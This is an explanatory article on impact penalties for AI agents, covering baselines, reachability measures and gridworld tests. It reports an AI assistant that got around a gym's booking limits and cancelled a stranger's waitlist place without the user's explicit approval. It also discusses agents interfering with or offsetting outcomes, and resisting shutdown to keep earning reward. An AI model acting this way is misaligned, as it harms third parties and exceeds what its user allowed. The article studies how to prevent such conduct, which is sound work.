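# Penalties for side effects and minor harms in an agent's utility function

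## Why side effects need a term in the utility function

An AI agent's utility function gives each outcome a number, which determines which outcomes the agent prefers. A side-effect penalty is a term that a designer subtracts from this function. The rest of the function scores the assigned task, while the penalty lowers the score of any plan that changes the world in ways the task does not require. The earliest proposals were meant for very powerful systems, whose side effects could be catastrophic, but the same term applies to smaller harms, such as breaking a vase or making a stranger lose their place in a queue.

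The queue example comes from an ABC News report in Australia on 10 August 2026 about a man named Andrew, who had let an AI assistant book his gym classes. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the assistant ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model operate websites and accounts on a user's behalf, and it bypassed the gym's limits to book classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could also move him up a waitlist. The booking system did not check whether the person cancelling a place was the person who held it. The assistant tried cancelling the place of the first person on the waitlist, and this worked, moving Andrew from fourth to third. When he asked it to restore that person's place, it replied that it could not.

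The evidence is thin in places. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, and Information Age reports considerable public doubt for that reason. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates the event to 30 April 2026, gives the model as Claude Opus 4.6, and pairs the ABC story with an earlier essay by the user himself. Bird wrote in that essay, *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, that the bot could cancel other members' reservations, but did not mention that it had removed anyone. The evidence for the removal is therefore the August coverage and the assistant's messages quoted there. The Australian Signals Directorate, or ASD (2026), took the report seriously enough to issue a notice the next day, and stressed that the user had not explicitly approved the removal.

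Andrew gained one position and somebody else lost a place altogether. Most human assistants would have seen that this was a bad trade without needing a rule. The case illustrates the problem better than it explains the cause, because nobody had written down a utility function for the assistant to maximise. The cause is easier to see in a simpler agent.

### What the objective leaves out

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its way. If the reward depends only on the box, the vase has zero weight, and the agent is indifferent between outcomes that differ only in whether the vase breaks. It will therefore break the vase if doing so shortens its path by one step. Amodei and colleagues concluded that such an agent might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" on its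 task.

A designer could add a negative reward for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short an electrical socket or damage the walls. Amodei and colleagues doubted that a designer could find and penalise every such disruption. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, pointed out that the list of penalties also has to grow with the agent's power, because new abilities allow outcomes that the earlier penalties do not cover. A paperclip-making system might first need a penalty for killing people, then one for imprisoning them, then one for reducing their happiness or sense of liberty. This difficulty is related to what AI researchers since the 1960s have called the frame problem, which is how to describe what an action changes without having to list the much larger set of things it leaves alone.

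A rule against cancelling other people's places would have been enough at the gym, and it would have been easy to write afterwards. To write it beforehand, Andrew would have had to guess that the booking system allowed such cancellations. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) accepted that hand-written penalties can suffice for an agent that works in a narrow set of environments. But they argued that writing penalties by hand takes a lot of human effort and is unlikely to scale to varied and complex environments.

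It is reasonable to expect that a general penalty on change may spare the designer from listing most side effects individually, for two reasons. First, side effects differ less than tasks do. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but both should probably avoid knocking over the furniture. Second, people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so a change nobody asked for is more likely to make things worse than better. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits an ideal reward into a part for the task and a part for how to behave in the environment regardless of the task. Designers can usually write the task part, and a penalty on large changes is a rough substitute for the environment part. Victoria Krakovna, in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), called this kind of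 research "minimalistic value alignment", because a rule of thumb such as low impact may be easier to capture than everything that people want.

A rival answer is to train the agent on so much human judgement that its objective no longer omits the vase. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from leading laboratories "will usually reject such kinds of behaviour". If he is right, training already does part of what a written penalty is meant to do, though a penalty could still help in the cases his "usually" leaves out.

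### The vocabulary of decision processes

Most work on side effects models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, in which time moves in steps and what happens next depends only on the present situation and the agent's choice. The **state** is a description of everything relevant at a given step, such as where the robot is and whether the vase is whole. An **action** is what the agent does at that step, and the **reward** is the number it receives for that action. A **policy** is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

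**Discounting** makes later rewards count for less. It multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away is worth 7.29 now. The **Q-value** of an action in a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. An agent that knows its Q-values can therefore act as well as possible by picking the action with the highest one.

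The **no-op** is the action of doing nothing for one time step. Krakovna and colleagues gave it the same effect as turning the agent off for that step. It lets us ask what would have happened without the agent's intervention.

### The general form

Armstrong and Levinstein wrote the agent's utility function as

U = u − λR

Here u is the task utility, which scores success at the assigned task, and R is the impact penalty, which grows with the agent's effect on the world. The weight λ sets how much task utility one unit of penalty cancels. (Armstrong and Levinstein used the letter μ for the weight, and Krakovna and colleagues used β.)

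If an agent maximizes u − λR, where u is its task utility, R is the penalty for side effects and λ is the penalty's weight, then u should have an upper bound and R should not. If u is unbounded, with one point for every paperclip, a plan that makes enough paperclips can outweigh any finite penalty. Now suppose that u has a maximum and that doing nothing scores zero on both terms. The agent then prefers a plan to doing nothing only if u exceeds λR, so R must be smaller than the maximum of u divided by λ. With u capped at 1 and λ at 0.1, the agent never chooses a plan whose expected penalty R exceeds 10. A cap on R would undo this limit, because damage beyond the cap would add nothing to the penalty.

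Armstrong and Levinstein added that a score close to the maximum of u should be fairly easy to reach. The agent then has little to gain from drastic measures, because modest ones can bring it close to the maximum. All of this holds only to the extent that R tracks the changes that matter, which is hard to achieve.

An earlier forum post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, had already identified defining the penalty function as the challenge. Armstrong and Levinstein were worried about superintelligent systems, which could satisfy the goal "filter spam" by shutting down the whole internet. A year later, Amodei and colleagues brought the problem into ordinary machine learning. They called the penalty an "impact regularizer" and described it as either a preference for reaching the goal with few side effects or a limited budget of impact. They proposed toy rooms full of vases as a first test.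 Both papers were conceptual, and the experiments came later.

### Side effects, impacts and harms

An *impact* is any difference the agent makes, so strictly speaking every action or failure to act has one. Armstrong and Levinstein gave the example of an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly as a result, and Alice wins. The effect is large, but they did not want it to count as high impact because so many small things could have swung the vote. A usable R has to ignore such differences.

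A *side effect* is a change the agent causes that its task did not call for. Breaking eggs to make an omelette is an impact but not a side effect. Side effects can be bad, neutral or good, and Amodei and colleagues observed that an agent need not avoid one that everybody likes. They regarded side effects as a proxy for negative externalities, the harms an action imposes on others.

A *harm* leaves someone worse off. The stranger's removal from the waitlist was a side effect and also a harm. Harms can belong to the task itself, as when someone instructs an agent to cancel a rival's booking, and then the word "side effect" no longer fits. (How to measure harm to particular people is a separate question, with its own proposals.)

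Designers mostly care about harm, but the penalty term R usually measures impact. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledged that they wanted low *negative* impact but penalised impact in general because nobody could define the negative part in advance. As a result, the penalty also falls on harmless changes and on the results the agent is there to produce.

Lindner and colleagues restricted their discussion to side effects that would persist even if the agent had found the best possible policy for its reward function. A robot that breaks a vase because it has not yet learned to steer has a different problem, which a better utility function will not fix.

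### The vase and the omelette

Krakovna and colleagues used two examples to show why a utility function should penalize damage instead of forbidding it. In one, an agent has to get from A to B quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, it has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Breaking the vase and breaking the eggs are both irreversible, but the agent can still get to B without breaking the vase.

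Suppose reaching B adds 10 to the agent's utility and each step subtracts 1. The direct path takes 4 steps and breaks the vase, for a penalty of R = 1. The detour takes 6 steps and breaks nothing. Suppose also that the omelette is worth 20, with R = 1 for breaking the eggs. We ignore discounting for now.

| Plan | Task utility u | Penalty R | Total U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path, vase breaks | 10 − 4 = 6 | 1 | 6 − λ |
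| Detour, vase intact | 10 − 6 = 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Make the omelette | 20 | 1 | 20 − λ |
| Do nothing in the kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent takes the detour when 6 − λ is less than 4, which means λ above 2. It makes the omelette when 20 − λ is more than 0, which means λ below 20. Any weight between 2 and 20 gives the wanted behaviour in both cases. With a weight below 2, the agent breaks the vase, and with one above 20 it still takes the detour to B but does nothing in the kitchen.

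A strict constraint has no such middle range. If the agent must never make its starting state unreachable, it can never break an egg to make an omelette, however much anyone wants one.

The formula does not distinguish intended breakage from side effects. Breaking the vase and breaking the eggs both have R = 1, so only the size of the task reward separates them. At λ = 3, the agent would not make an omelette worth 2.5, but it would break a vase if going around it took five extra steps. The penalty therefore prevents damage only when avoiding it would sacrifice little task reward. This often, but not always, matches the distinction between side effects and intended effects.

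Discounting also raises the penalty needed to protect the vase. *Impact Regularization*, by Turner and Multicore, describes an agent rewarded for crossing a room, whose best policy under discounting is to sprint across and leave a huge mess. With γ = 0.9 and the arrival reward given on the last step, the direct path is worth about 3.85 before any penalty and the detour about 1.22. The difference is about 2.6, compared with 2 without discounting, so if the vase stands at the first step, λ must exceed about 2.6 for the agent to take the detour.

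### The choices hidden in R = 1

Assigning R = 1 to a broken vase depends on several earlier choices. Krakovna and colleagues separated two of them: the baseline state and the measure of deviation from it. Lindner and colleagues treated the penalty's weight as a third design decision.

The **baseline** is the actual or imagined situation with which the agent's effect is compared. It might be the room as the robot found it, or as it would have been if the robot had stood still. These can differ if something else in the room moves, such as a cat that knocks over the vase.

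The **deviation measure** is the formula for how far the present situation differs from the baseline. It determines whether a vase counts the same as an egg, and whether a moved chair counts at all. The result depends heavily on how the agent represents the world. Amodei and colleagues noted that a spinning fan may be represented as a constant environment or as a constantly changing one.

The **weight** λ then converts the deviation into units of task utility. The range from 2 to 20 was easy to find only because both tasks and all their rewards were known in advance, which is rarely true outside an example.

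In the gym case, the baseline could be the waitlist as it would have been if the assistant had sent no cancellation, and the deviation measure could be the number of other people who lost a place. If task utility is the number of positions Andrew gains, removing one person ahead of him adds 1 to task utility and incurs a penalty of λ. The assistant therefore leaves the stranger on the waitlist whenever λ is greater than 1.

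## What the agent's effect is compared with

In the gym example, the baseline was the waitlist as it would have been without the assistant's cancellation. Suppose the baseline were instead the waitlist as the assistant first found it. When a member gave up her own place, the list would differ more from the baseline and the penalty would rise, even though the assistant had nothing to do with the change. The assistant could then lower its penalty by stopping members from cancelling.

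Researchers have mostly considered four baselines, which differ in how they treat changes that would have happened anyway and in how long they penalize the agent for changes it caused.

### A world without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein compared the actual world with one in which the AI is never switched on. To give that second world a definite probability, they imagined a start signal that travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI estimates how likely various futures are if the signal gets through and if the gas blocks it. The penalty R grows with the difference between the two sets of probabilities. The chance of failure can be as small as the designers like, because a conditional probability does not depend on how likely its condition is.

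This baseline assumes that the world would have been acceptable without the AI and that people would not have gone on to turn one on. The second assumption is doubtful. Armstrong and Levinstein noted that if the signal failed, the designers would probably try again, so the baseline world would soon contain a working AI too. They also suggested sealing the AI in a box so that nobody outside could see whether it was running. The box is meant to remove the effects of people knowing that the AI exists, leaving only the effects of its decisions, rather than to confine the AI.

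An event that the AI has no part in is about equally likely in both worlds, so the AI gains nothing by preventing it. But the results people want from the AI also make the two worlds differ, so the AI may have a reason to undo them. This problem is easier to see with a simpler baseline, in which the AI is present but idle.

### The starting state

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent began. It requires only a record of that state, not a model of what might have happened. Earlier work on safe exploration used it to train agents that could return to where they started. According to Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, this baseline assumes that the world is well arranged at the start, and it can penalise the agent even for the movement of a clock's hands.

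Krakovna and colleagues built a small test world to show what goes wrong. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after every action, and a hungry person eats it at the end of the belt. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether it leaves the dish alone or knocks it off the belt on the way.

Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. The starting state contained it, so the agent is penalized for the loss. It can avoid the penalty by knocking the dish off the belt before the person gets it. This is called **interference**, which means preventing changes the agent did not cause, in order to lower its penalty.

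Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turned this idea into a definition. They set the task reward to zero, so that only the penalty matters, and compare the agent's policies with a default policy such as doing nothing. If any policy scores better than the default, the agent has an incentive to interfere. An agent with no task should leave the person's dinner alone, but with the starting-state baseline it can score better by taking it away.

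### Inaction since the start

The **inaction baseline** is the state the world would be in now if the agent had chosen the no-op at every step from the start. Computing it requires a model that simulates this imaginary history alongside the real one. The person eats the sushi in both histories, so the agent incurs no penalty for it and has no reason to interfere.

This differs slightly from Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline. Lindner and colleagues observed that an agent can influence its environment just by being there, as an idle robot does when it blocks a doorway. According to Turner and colleagues, the inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way will make the world well arranged if the agent leaves it alone, even if it doesn't start out that way.

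That assumption fails when the agent's job is to stop something bad from happening. In a second test world, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt during a 20-step episode. In the imaginary history the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline.

Suppose the agent removes the vase at step 5 and then loses 1 point for each of the 15 remaining steps in which the vase is whole. If it keeps the vase, it scores 50 − 15 = 35. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks two steps later, it scores 50 − 2 = 48. An agent is **offsetting** when it undoes a wanted result, after being rewarded for it, to lower the penalty.

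No positive weight fixes this, whereas a range of weights worked for the vase in the hallway and the omelette. With a penalty of c per step, keeping the vase scores 50 − 15c and putting it back scores 50 − 2c, so putting it back scores higher for every positive c. When c is above 25, the agent does not rescue the vase in the first place.

### Inaction for the last step only

Turner and colleagues proposed the **stepwise inaction baseline**, which compares the result of the agent's last action with what would have followed from the previous state if the agent had done nothing. When the agent lifts the vase off the belt, it receives a penalty of 1 for the difference between lifting it and not lifting it. At the next step, the comparison starts from a world in which the vase is already safe, so the agent receives no penalty for keeping it there. The agent scores 49 and would gain nothing by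 putting the vase back.

Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero under this baseline, so the agent has no incentive to interfere with the sushi either. The assumption is that the rest of the world, including other people, keeps readjusting to what the agent has done. But moving the baseline at every step makes the agent's preferences inconsistent over time.

It also misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt. The vase is still whole just afterwards, so there is little to penalise. By the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the agent's earlier action, and the vase would have broken even if the agent had done nothing in the last step, so the agent is never penalised for the breakage.

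**Inaction rollouts** fix this by comparing two rollouts, or simulated futures, in which the agent does nothing further. One starts from the state after the agent's action, and the other from the state that the no-op would have produced. The penalty depends on how the two futures differ. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent is penalized when it puts the vase on the belt.

Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at a single later step, which is easy to compute but misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues compared them at every step and gave later differences less weight. For the simplest of their deviation measures, the penalty is

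R = (1 − γ)(d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …)

where dₖ is the deviation between the two futures k steps ahead. If the vase breaks after two steps, then d₀ and d₁ are 0 and every later d is 1. The sum comes to γ², so with γ = 0.9 the agent pays 0.81 of the full charge for a broken vase.

Rollouts are also flawed because the agent cannot act again inside them. Lindner and colleagues gave the example of an agent that jumps. It may be able to land, but the simulation freezes it after take-off, so the penalty reflects a jump without a proper landing. They suggested that the rollout after the agent's action could follow the agent's current policy instead.

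### The sushi and vase experiments

In a revised version of their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested every baseline described above except Armstrong and Levinstein's. They used tabular Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a separate Q-value estimate for each action in each state and updates it from experience. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. It began by acting at random, explored less and less over the first 9,000, and did not explore in the last 1,000.

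Krakovna and colleagues judged the agents by a performance score that the agents never saw. The score represented what the designer really wanted, including safe behaviour. They scaled it so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 meant the unwanted one, and averaged it over 20 training runs, each with a different random seed.

The experiments combined each baseline with three deviation measures. Unreachability is how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. Relative reachability counts how many states have become harder to reach, and attainable utility measures changes in how well the agent could do on other goals. Some variants penalized only losses, while others penalized any change.

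| Baseline | Sushi belt | Vase belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent removes the sushi under relative reachability and attainable utility, but not under unreachability | Agent keeps the vase |
| Inaction since the start | Agent leaves the sushi | Agent puts the vase back in five of eight variants |
| Stepwise inaction | Agent leaves the sushi | Agent keeps the vase |

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi belt and 0.98 on the vase belt. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 on the sushi belt. A penalty with this badly chosen baseline was worse there than no penalty, because it gave the agent a reason to interfere with the sushi.

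Unreachability with the starting-state baseline passed the sushi test because the agent could not get back to the starting state whatever it did. The penalty therefore stayed at its maximum and did not affect the agent's choices. Krakovna told AXRP that this was an artefact of the test world.

On the vase belt, two of the eight variants with the inaction baseline avoided offsetting. They penalized only irreversible losses, and taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent had no penalty to avoid. A third variant avoided offsetting some of the time, and Krakovna and colleagues thought this was probably because its training had not converged.

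The failures are stronger evidence than the successes. For each penalty in each test world, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of λ between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score, so a baseline that failed did so even at the most favourable of these weights. The baselines that passed were helped by this score, which designers would not usually have outside a test, and by a perfect model of what the no-op would do.

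Turner and colleagues ran their own comparison and found the same pattern. The agent with the starting-state baseline stopped a pallet that was on its way to a person, and the agent with the inaction baseline put a rescued vase back on the belt. The agent with the stepwise baseline did neither. Because they borrowed the vase belt from Krakovna and colleagues, their results are stronger evidence that the finding can be repeated than that it holds in different kinds of environments.

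### Offsetting that people want

These results seemed to favour the stepwise baseline, but Krakovna later changed her mind about it. In a 2020 paper, she and her colleagues describe an agent that has to go to the store. It opens the front door to leave, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. We want the agent to close the door behind it, which means offsetting part of what it has just done.

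With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door. Once it is outside, the baseline includes both the open door and the coming breakage, so the agent walks off to the store without closing the door. Vika's 2020 LessWrong post, *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, made the general point that a stepwise baseline gives an agent no incentive to undo a delayed effect it has already set up.

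The inaction baseline handles the door correctly. If the agent had never moved, the door would have stayed shut and the vase would be whole, so the agent would keep receiving a penalty for a broken vase. The 2020 paper recommended this baseline for that reason and relied on the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. On the vase belt, the agent could receive a reward for every step in which the vase is intact, instead of only once for the rescue. If that reward is 2 per step and the penalty is 1, the agent gains a net 1 per step by keeping the vase intact.

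Lindner and colleagues objected that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also make the agent ignore the side effects of earning it. The agent would also have a reason to resist being turned off after finishing the task, since the reward continues. And many tasks have no definite end.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked about an AI that invents a cure for cancer. Patients then live longer and go on to do all sorts of things, and a designer could hardly list all these good consequences in the reward. Krakovna agreed that this was difficult. She mentioned one option, resetting the baseline when the agent completes its task so that the benefits become part of the new baseline, but called it "a bit hacky".

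Lindner and colleagues proposed using a causal graph, which maps what causes what. The agent would have to leave the effects of reaching its goal in place, but it could offset any others. The vase on the belt is intact because the agent did its job, so it should stay intact. The draught through the open door does not follow from arriving at the store, so the agent may prevent it. This distinction gives the right answer in both cases, but it requires a causal graph of the environment and a task with a clear goal.

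### When doing nothing means a crash

Both inaction baselines depend on the no-op being a sensible point of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged in the earlier paper that it sometimes is not. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. The stepwise baseline therefore compares each of the agent's actions with a crash, which would also spill any coffee in the car. An agent that drives safely but spills coffee all over the car receives no penalty for the spill. If the deviation measure penalizes improvements as well as losses, the agent may even be penalized for keeping the car on the road.

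Comparing with inaction from the start of the episode does not always solve this. Lindner and colleagues pointed out that an agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving, and then doing nothing from the start also leads to a crash.

Lindner and colleagues concluded that the baseline should be a safe policy, which experts might have to design for each environment. For the car, it could be following the road. In the 2020 paper, the baseline is instead meant to describe what happens by default, good or bad, so that the agent is not penalized for outcomes it did not cause. A default full of wrecks seems unlikely to serve this purpose for the car, because it also hides damage that the agent did cause. Comparison with a road-following policy would reveal the spilled coffee, but somebody has to write that policy, and a general penalty was supposed to spare designers that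 work.

A different problem arises in chaotic environments, where moving at all may eventually lead to different weather from standing still, so every action seems to have a large impact. A high λ then makes the agent do nothing, while a low λ can let serious damage pass unnoticed among the harmless differences. Lindner and colleagues added that the problem gets worse as the agent becomes better at predicting the detailed consequences of its actions.

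They suggested returning to Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities instead of two particular histories. If the weather is equally unpredictable whether or not the agent moves, the probabilities hardly change and the penalty is small. In 2021, they knew of no penalty that had implemented this idea.

The 2020 paper uses an example to show why comparing averages can fail. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a person will walk into the room and knock over a vase. The agent should neither stop the person nor break the vase itself. But an agent that always stopped the person, and broke the vase itself one time in ten, would leave the probability of a broken vase unchanged. The paper instead proposes comparing histories with the same random events, so that the person enters in both or in neither. A simulator can do this by reusing its random seed, but it is unclear how to do it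 outside a simulation.

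## Measuring how far the world has changed

A deviation measure expresses as a number how much a situation differs from the baseline the designer has chosen. This is hard because every action changes everything a little. Armstrong and Levinstein observed that turning the AI on changes where particles end up, and that these differences grow with time. The measure should give little weight to a slight shift in the position of the US president's atoms and a lot of weight to the AI escaping and killing everyone.

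The simplest measure, counting the variables that an action affects, fails because every action affects all of them. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, gives the example of twitching your thumb, which moves atoms that exert a tiny gravitational pull on atoms on the other side of the galaxy. The count is therefore at its maximum for every action, so the penalty is always the same and doesn't change which action the agent chooses. Tests might not reveal the problem, because an AI with a crude model of the world would see few connections between things and act cautiously until it learned enough physics to see that everything is connected.

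Measuring the size of changes is better than counting them, but the measure has to reflect what people care about. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) repeats an example of Stuart Armstrong's in which an AI realises that it has put the Earth very slightly off balance, which will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing every human would be a trivial change compared with moving that much mass.

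### Comparing futures with and without the AI

To compare the probabilities of futures with the AI on (X) and off (¬X), Armstrong and Levinstein needed a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The standard one, for distributions P and Q, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log [P(w) / Q(w)]

The sum runs over all possible worlds w. Let P be the distribution with the AI off and Q the distribution with it on. Every world possible under P contains an AI that is off, so Q gives that world probability zero. The fraction then has a zero in its denominator, so the divergence is infinite whether the AI makes one paperclip or conquers the galaxy.

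Armstrong and Levinstein suggested that a bounded divergence might work instead, but left the question open. A bound alone is not enough. Total variation distance, for example, is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability and never exceeds 1. But it equals 1 whenever two distributions have no world in common, so it would also be the same for every AI.

Their main proposal avoids this problem by grouping similar worlds into cells, which they called coarse graining. The designers choose a huge number of varied facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds belong to the same cell if all these variables have the same values in both, so a world with the AI and a world without it can share a cell. If V_w stands for the values in world w, the penalty is

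R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

If some combination of values has a probability of 0.02 without the AI and 0.05 with it, then R is at least 0.03. The AI only estimates these probabilities, so nobody has to measure the variables. The designers have to leave out variables that directly reveal whether the AI is on, such as its electricity consumption. The hope is that with billions of variables, an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. An AI that already controlled the world could set them to any values, so the penalty has to deter it from starting to take control.

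Comparing probabilities keeps chaotic changes from dominating the penalty only if the AI estimates the probabilities with and without its actions first, and then subtracts. *The mathematics of reduced impact*, the forum post that had earlier proposed the cells, considered an AI that knows its actions will cause a hurricane somewhere but can't tell where. Its two probability estimates for each cell are almost the same, so the difference between them is small. But if the AI directly estimates how different the two futures will be, it gets a large difference, because it knows that the hurricanes will be in different places.

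One commenter on the post objected that the AI would try to keep its impact low by deploying nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out butterfly effects and keep the variables on their original path. A similar worry on Arbital is that an AI might set up a weather-control system so that its later actions no longer disturb the weather.

Taking the largest single difference can also miss a large change that is spread over many cells. Suppose a million cells are equally likely without the AI, and a completely different million are equally likely with it. The AI has changed everything the variables describe, but R is only one millionth. Adding up the differences over all cells gives 2, the highest possible value, so a sum works better here. The forum post used a sum, and Armstrong and Levinstein allowed for "softer" versions of their maximum.

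### How much the AI's presence matters

Armstrong and Levinstein also proposed to measure how important it is to know that the AI is on. If the AI has little effect, this fact should not change anyone's expectations much. They wrote the penalty as

R = max over u′ and S of |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

Here E is the expected value, u′ is one of a large set of utility functions, and S is any collection of other facts about the world. The set of utility functions should cover roughly everything people may care about, which makes the measure less sensitive to changes such as a shift in a planet's orbit, unless they affect something people value. However, somebody has to choose the set, and Armstrong and Levinstein suggested that the AI itself or another superintelligence might do so. The designers would also have to put the utility functions on a common scale, because doubling one doubles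 its contribution to the difference.

A variant is to check whether the AI changes the importance of other facts. *The mathematics of reduced impact* gives the example of the fact that someone could hack the human mind with a complicated combination of lights and sounds. This fact is less important than the name of the next US president if nobody builds an AI this year, but presumably more important if a superintelligent AI wants to take over the world this year.

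Armstrong and Levinstein's third idea was that an AI nobody can detect has had little impact. If someone lived in London in the 19th century and left no record whatsoever, they probably did not change the world much. To turn this into a number, imagine an ideal observer who looks back from, say, 50 years in the future and receives a random share ρ of all the facts about that time. The measure is

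R = the smallest ρ for which the expected value of P(facts | X) / P(facts | ¬X), or of the inverse ratio, is greater than 10

An observer would need only a tiny sample of the evidence to detect an AI that has rebuilt the planet, because its traces are everywhere, but would need much more to detect one that has made a few paperclips. R, as Armstrong and Levinstein defined it, is therefore smaller for an AI with a larger impact. Subtracting λR from the task utility would reward the AI for leaving traces, so a designer would have to subtract something like λ(1 − R) instead.

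All these measures require the AI to estimate probabilities for the future of the whole world, and the last one also requires it to guess what an ideal observer would conclude. The first measures that researchers tested in experiments were much narrower.

### What the agent can still reach

Krakovna and colleagues measured change by asking which states the agent could still get to. If the agent breaks a vase, every state with that vase intact becomes unreachable. They defined the **reachability** of state y from state x as

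R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᵣ^N]

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor for reachability. (This R, with two states in brackets, is not the penalty R.) The agent's current state has a reachability of 1, and a state it can never get to has a reachability of 0. With γᵣ = 0.9, a state that is three steps away has a reachability of 0.729. With γᵣ = 1, the number of steps does not matter, and reachability is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get to y.

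The simplest penalty based on reachability is **unreachability**, or 1 − R(s; s′), where s is the present state and s′ is the baseline. If the agent could restore the baseline in two steps, the penalty is 0.19 with γᵣ = 0.9 and zero with γᵣ = 1. The discounted version therefore penalizes changes that take time to undo as well as permanent ones.

The flaw in unreachability is that it gives every permanent change the same penalty of 1. An agent cannot restore the baseline whether it breaks one vase or a hundred. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent that has already broken one vase has no further reason to spare the other ninety-nine. With the stepwise baseline, each new breakage incurs a new penalty, but a single action that smashes all hundred vases still gets the same penalty as one that smashes a single vase. Barnett (2019) added in *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* that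 all actions in a complex environment are in some sense irreversible. Unreachability then has the same problem as counting affected variables, since the penalty is at its maximum whatever the agent does.

### Relative reachability

To make the penalty depend on the amount of damage, Krakovna and colleagues looked at all states instead of only the baseline. **Relative reachability** is the average loss of reachability over the set of all states, which has |S| members:

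d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

For each state y, we compare its reachability from the baseline s′ with its reachability from the present state s. If y is harder to reach from s, the loss counts towards the penalty. If y is easier to reach from s, the difference is negative and the max replaces it with zero, so gains for some states never cancel losses for others.

Relative reachability can capture side effects that a penalty for reducing *empowerment*, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future states, would miss. Krakovna and colleagues imagined an agent that destroys the sushi on a conveyor belt and puts a vase there instead. The agent might have just as many options as before, so its empowerment would not fall. Relative reachability would still count the loss of every state that contains the sushi.

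The measure depends on what the agent can reach, which is not always what matters to other people. Suppose the assistant that removed a stranger from the gym waitlist had been able to put them back. With γᵣ = 1, the removal would have incurred no penalty, even if the assistant never reversed it. Naiff and Goel argued more generally that a powerful enough agent can take drastic actions and still keep its ability to achieve other goals. Gaining power could therefore reduce the agent's penalty for doing damage.

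### The box experiment

Krakovna and colleagues compared these measures in a test world from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a collection of small grids on which an agent moves one square at a time. A box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it is stuck for good. A slightly longer path lets the agent push the box to the right instead, and it can push the box back afterwards. The hidden performance score is 10 points lower if the box ends up in a corner and 5 points lower if it ends up against a continuous wall.

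Even the careful path is irreversible. The agent can push the box back to where it was, but it ends up on the other side of the box, so it cannot restore the exact starting state. Unreachability is therefore 1 on both paths once the box has moved, and the agent has no reason to take the longer, careful path. Relative reachability is higher when the box is in the corner, because the agent can then no longer reach any state in which the box is elsewhere.

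The results matched this reasoning. On a scale where 1 means the careful path and 0 means the corner, Krakovna and colleagues found that unreachability scored 0 with all three baselines, the same as no penalty. Relative reachability and attainable utility both scored close to 1 with all three. The starting state and inaction baselines are identical here because nothing moves unless the agent moves it.

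A different weight would not have helped unreachability, because it gave both paths the same penalty. Relative reachability succeeded, but the agent only had to choose between two positions of a single box, so the test did not show how the penalty grows when the agent damages many things.

### One vase, two vases, a hundred vases

Krakovna and colleagues worked out a case with two vases that the agent can break but not repair. There are four states, depending on which vases are intact. With both intact, the agent can reach all four. After breaking one vase, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 1/2, the fraction of states it can no longer reach.

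The same counting works for any number of vases, although the general case is not in their paper. With n vases there are 2ⁿ states. If the agent breaks k of them, it can still reach 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ states. If all states count equally and γᵣ = 1, the share it has lost is

1 − 2⁻ᵏ

| Vases broken | Total penalty | Penalty added by the last vase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
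| 10 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

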